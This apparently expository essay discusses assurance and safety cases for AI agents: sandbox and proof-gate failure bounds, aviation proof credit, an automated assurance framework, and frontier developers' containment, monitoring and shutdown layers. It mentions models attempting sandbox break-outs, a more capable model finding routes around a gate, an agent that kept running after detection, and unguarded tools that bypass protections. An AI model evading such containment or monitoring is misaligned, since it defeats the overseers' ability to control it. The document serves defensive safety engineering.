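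If the gate is perfect, no forbidden write gets through. Both protections can fail only if the gate is imperfect, so

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{sandbox fails}) \times \Pr(\text{gate is imperfect})$$

With a failure rate of 0.001 for the sandbox and a 1% chance that the gate is imperfect, the result is

$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or one forbidden request in 100,000.

The two factors can be multiplied because the second is the probability that the gate contains a flaw, not a failure rate. Whether the gate is flawed was fixed when its developers finished it and doesn't change between requests. For a sandbox with a known failure rate, the next random request is equally likely to defeat the sandbox whether or not the gate is flawed. The bound is also cautious, since it assumes that a flawed gate fails every time the sandbox does.

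The one in 100,000 is an average over two very different cases. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 forbidden requests a day. There is a 99% chance that the gate is perfect and nothing gets through, and a 1% chance that it is flawed and may let through up to ten writes a day. The average is at most one write every ten days, which describes neither case.

The calculation applies only if every write passes through both protections and each can block it alone. It doesn't apply to a network drive that the agent can reach but neither protection covers. The sandbox's failure rate must be estimated from requests like those it will face. In this example, that rate is a 95% upper bound, so we can have at most 95% confidence in the product.

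The formula treats both numbers as known. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, state the bound at the aleatory level, which covers chance alone and not doubt about the numbers themselves. In practice, doubts about the two numbers may be linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rushed team built both protections, in which case the sandbox has a failure rate of 0.002 and the gate has a 2% chance of a flaw. Otherwise, both are flawless. The averages are again 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.00002, twice the earlier figure.

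If an attacker has found the sandbox's weakness, the first factor rises to 1 and the bound becomes 0.01, which is a thousand times worse. The bound doesn't grow with the number of attempts, because an attacker can't defeat a perfect gate however long they search. A low failure rate from testing doesn't protect against repeated attempts in this way.

### Where the 0.01 could come from

A valid proof doesn't make the gate perfect in Rushby's sense, since perfection is relative to the top claim and not to the gate's own specification. A wrong policy, a compiler bug or an unguarded tool all count as imperfections. If *d*₁ to *d*₅ are the probabilities that each of the five assumptions is false, and the proof itself is beyond doubt, then

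$$\Pr(\text{gate is imperfect}) \;\le\; d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5$$

To keep the total at 0.01, the average doubt about each assumption can be no more than 0.002, or one in 500.

That is a demanding standard. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification mistakes in 35 of 2,005 harnesses (1.7%) from well-run projects. If the gate's policy were as likely to contain a mistake as a typical harness, that risk alone would exceed the whole allowance, even before counting the other four assumptions. A short policy that several people have reviewed and tested with planted bugs is probably less likely to be wrong, but nobody has a record of 500 similar gates from which to count the flawed ones.

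Rushby argues that more verification makes perfection more likely, which is reasonable but doesn't yield a probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, restrict the approach to components simple enough for perfection to be plausible. A 50-line path check may qualify, but a complete agent framework almost certainly doesn't.

A team that can defend only 90% confidence in its gate should use 0.1, which is easier to defend than 0.01 chosen because it looked small enough. The bound for random requests is then 0.0001, still ten times lower than with the sandbox alone.

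### Credit for proofs in aviation

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, sets out rules for which tests a proof can replace. Under DO-178C, developers normally test a program against its detailed requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. DO-333 lets them prove that the program meets a requirement instead. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and developers must justify every assumption behind the analysis.

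Developers who verify code only by proof need a substitute for test coverage. They must show that the requirements are complete, and look for unintended data flows and for code that does not correspond to any requirement. These checks are needed because proofs of the individual requirements can all succeed even when the program also contains a function nobody asked for.

A proof about source code counts as evidence about the compiled program only if developers also show that compilation preserves the proved property. Even then, tests on the target computer are necessary because they reveal problems in how the software and hardware work together, such as in handling interrupts or memory. Proofs about the program usually assume that these interactions work correctly.

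If the workspace gate were aircraft software, its proof could replace most of the tests of individual paths. The team would still have to run the compiled gate on the kind of machine that will host it, with the real file system, a full disk and many requests at once. Differential testing of the kind AWS uses for Cedar could also connect a proved model to the running code.

### The Composable Assurance Framework

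Agent software may change every day, and nobody can rewrite a long safety document that often. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes assembling the assurance case automatically. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with six fields: the property, a description, how it is measured, the value, a link to the evidence, and the conditions under which it holds. The record also contains a hash of the file it describes, so reviewers can detect when a result for one version is used for another.

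Rules then combine the records. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95. Its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the framework calculates a new value:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8{,}000 + 0.80 \times 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.92$$

After deployment, a monitoring service detects that the chatbot's rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy triggers an alert when the rate exceeds 3% and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%, so both happen automatically.

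The chatbot is an illustration, not a trial in a real company, and its assurance case includes no formal proof. Zhao intends the framework to record proofs like any other evidence. That would be useful because the conditions field could hold a proof's verified scope, and the hash would tie the proof to one build.

The combination rules need more scrutiny. The 0.92 is correct for a document picked at random, but if most users ask about the new material, the relevant figure is closer to 0.80. Another example combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in a vote and takes the lower score as a conservative value. But the two models could both be right on as few as 40% of inputs, so if the vote fails whenever they disagree, the true score could be as low as 0.4.

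The rule for truthfulness has a logical gap. As Zhao writes it, a valid claim that the chatbot is truthful implies that its documents are accurate and that it retrieves the right ones. The deployment check applies the rule in reverse, accepting the chatbot as truthful when both conditions hold. But a chatbot can meet both conditions and still misquote the document it retrieves. In an ordinary assurance case, a reviewer looking for defeaters would have a good chance of spotting this gap. Automation makes it easier to miss because the rule runs on every update and always returns a result.

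The top claim for the workspace holds only if the proof and all five assumptions hold, because one unguarded route to the disk would defeat it, however good the other evidence is. Some of these assumptions also need human judgement. Zhao suggests a signed expert review for properties that are hard to measure, which would suit the question of whether a policy expresses what people meant.

### Safety cases at frontier developers

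OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

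OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can stop the run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 lists four layers: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It runs models inside sandboxes, virtual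 machines and a network boundary, and has its strongest models try to break out.

The two news reports describe evidence from evaluations, attempted break-outs and monitoring, and neither mentions a formal proof among these safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published much larger proofs, but those concern open-source libraries, so in a safety case for a model they would support claims about individual components.

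OpenAI's layers resemble the arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in nuclear power stations. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system acts as a last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, while the other two reduce how often it has to act. The news reports about OpenAI don't describe a last layer with that level of assurance.

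The shutdown mechanism might be a good place to start. OpenAI's Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and also stops it if Control Room becomes unavailable. The delay exists because servers store the permission to run for a short time before they check it again. A team could try to prove that no server produces output on an expired permission. The proof would have to assume that clocks are accurate and that all output goes through these servers.

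Fast shutdown helps only after someone gives the order. In the September DNS incident, monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. An assurance case that covered only the shutdown mechanism would leave out most of that delay.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, even in theory. He expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements and to give companies a stamp of approval while they carry on. Proofs about components don't answer this objection. They can greatly strengthen a claim like "the agent can't write outside its workspace", but the top claim in the kind of safety case Westover describes is that the model will neither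 cause harm nor escape human control. Most of the argument for that claim concerns what the model might do through channels it is allowed to use.

### What to recheck after an update

An update can leave a proof intact and still invalidate the case built on it. For the workspace agent, the consequences depend on what changed:

| Change | Does the gate's proof still hold? | What the team has to recheck |
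|---|---|---|
| A new model | Yes, because it covers every action | The sandbox trials, since the new model may make different requests |
| A new tool | Yes | Whether the tool can reach the disk by itself |
| New gate code | Not until the checker accepts it again | The proof, the planted bugs and the hash |
| A new compiler or runtime | For the source code, yes; for the machine code, no | The compiled gate, including its behaviour when it fails |
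| A new kernel or sandbox setting | Yes | Other routes to the disk, and the sandbox trials |
| A new policy or workspace folder | Only for the old rule | The proof and the meaning of the new rule |

Companies change the model more often than anything else, and this is when the proof saves the most work. The gate's theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on the model, but the results of the 3,000 trials may not apply, because those trials were representative of the old model's requests. A more capable model may also find ways around the gate that the old one missed, so the team should repeat its bypass attempts with the new model.

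To avoid repeating every check, Zhao's framework follows the recorded dependencies forward from a changed file and re-evaluates only the claims that rely on it. This can save a lot of computation, but it works only for dependencies that somebody recorded. Suppose a developer adds an email tool that saves attachments to a temporary folder outside `/work`. Neither the gate nor its proof depends on the email tool, so the framework rechecks neither, even though the top claim is now false. To catch this, the case needs a claim that lists every tool and its disk access, and any change to the list has to trigger a new review.

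An assurance case can lose support without any update to the deployed files. For example, researchers may discover a flaw in the kernel or the proof checker while every hash still matches. OpenAI's September guidelines require that, during training, a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security vulnerability, immediately trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. A company with a workspace agent could do the same by recording which assumption each outside component supports and deciding in advance which write permissions to withdraw when an assumption fails.
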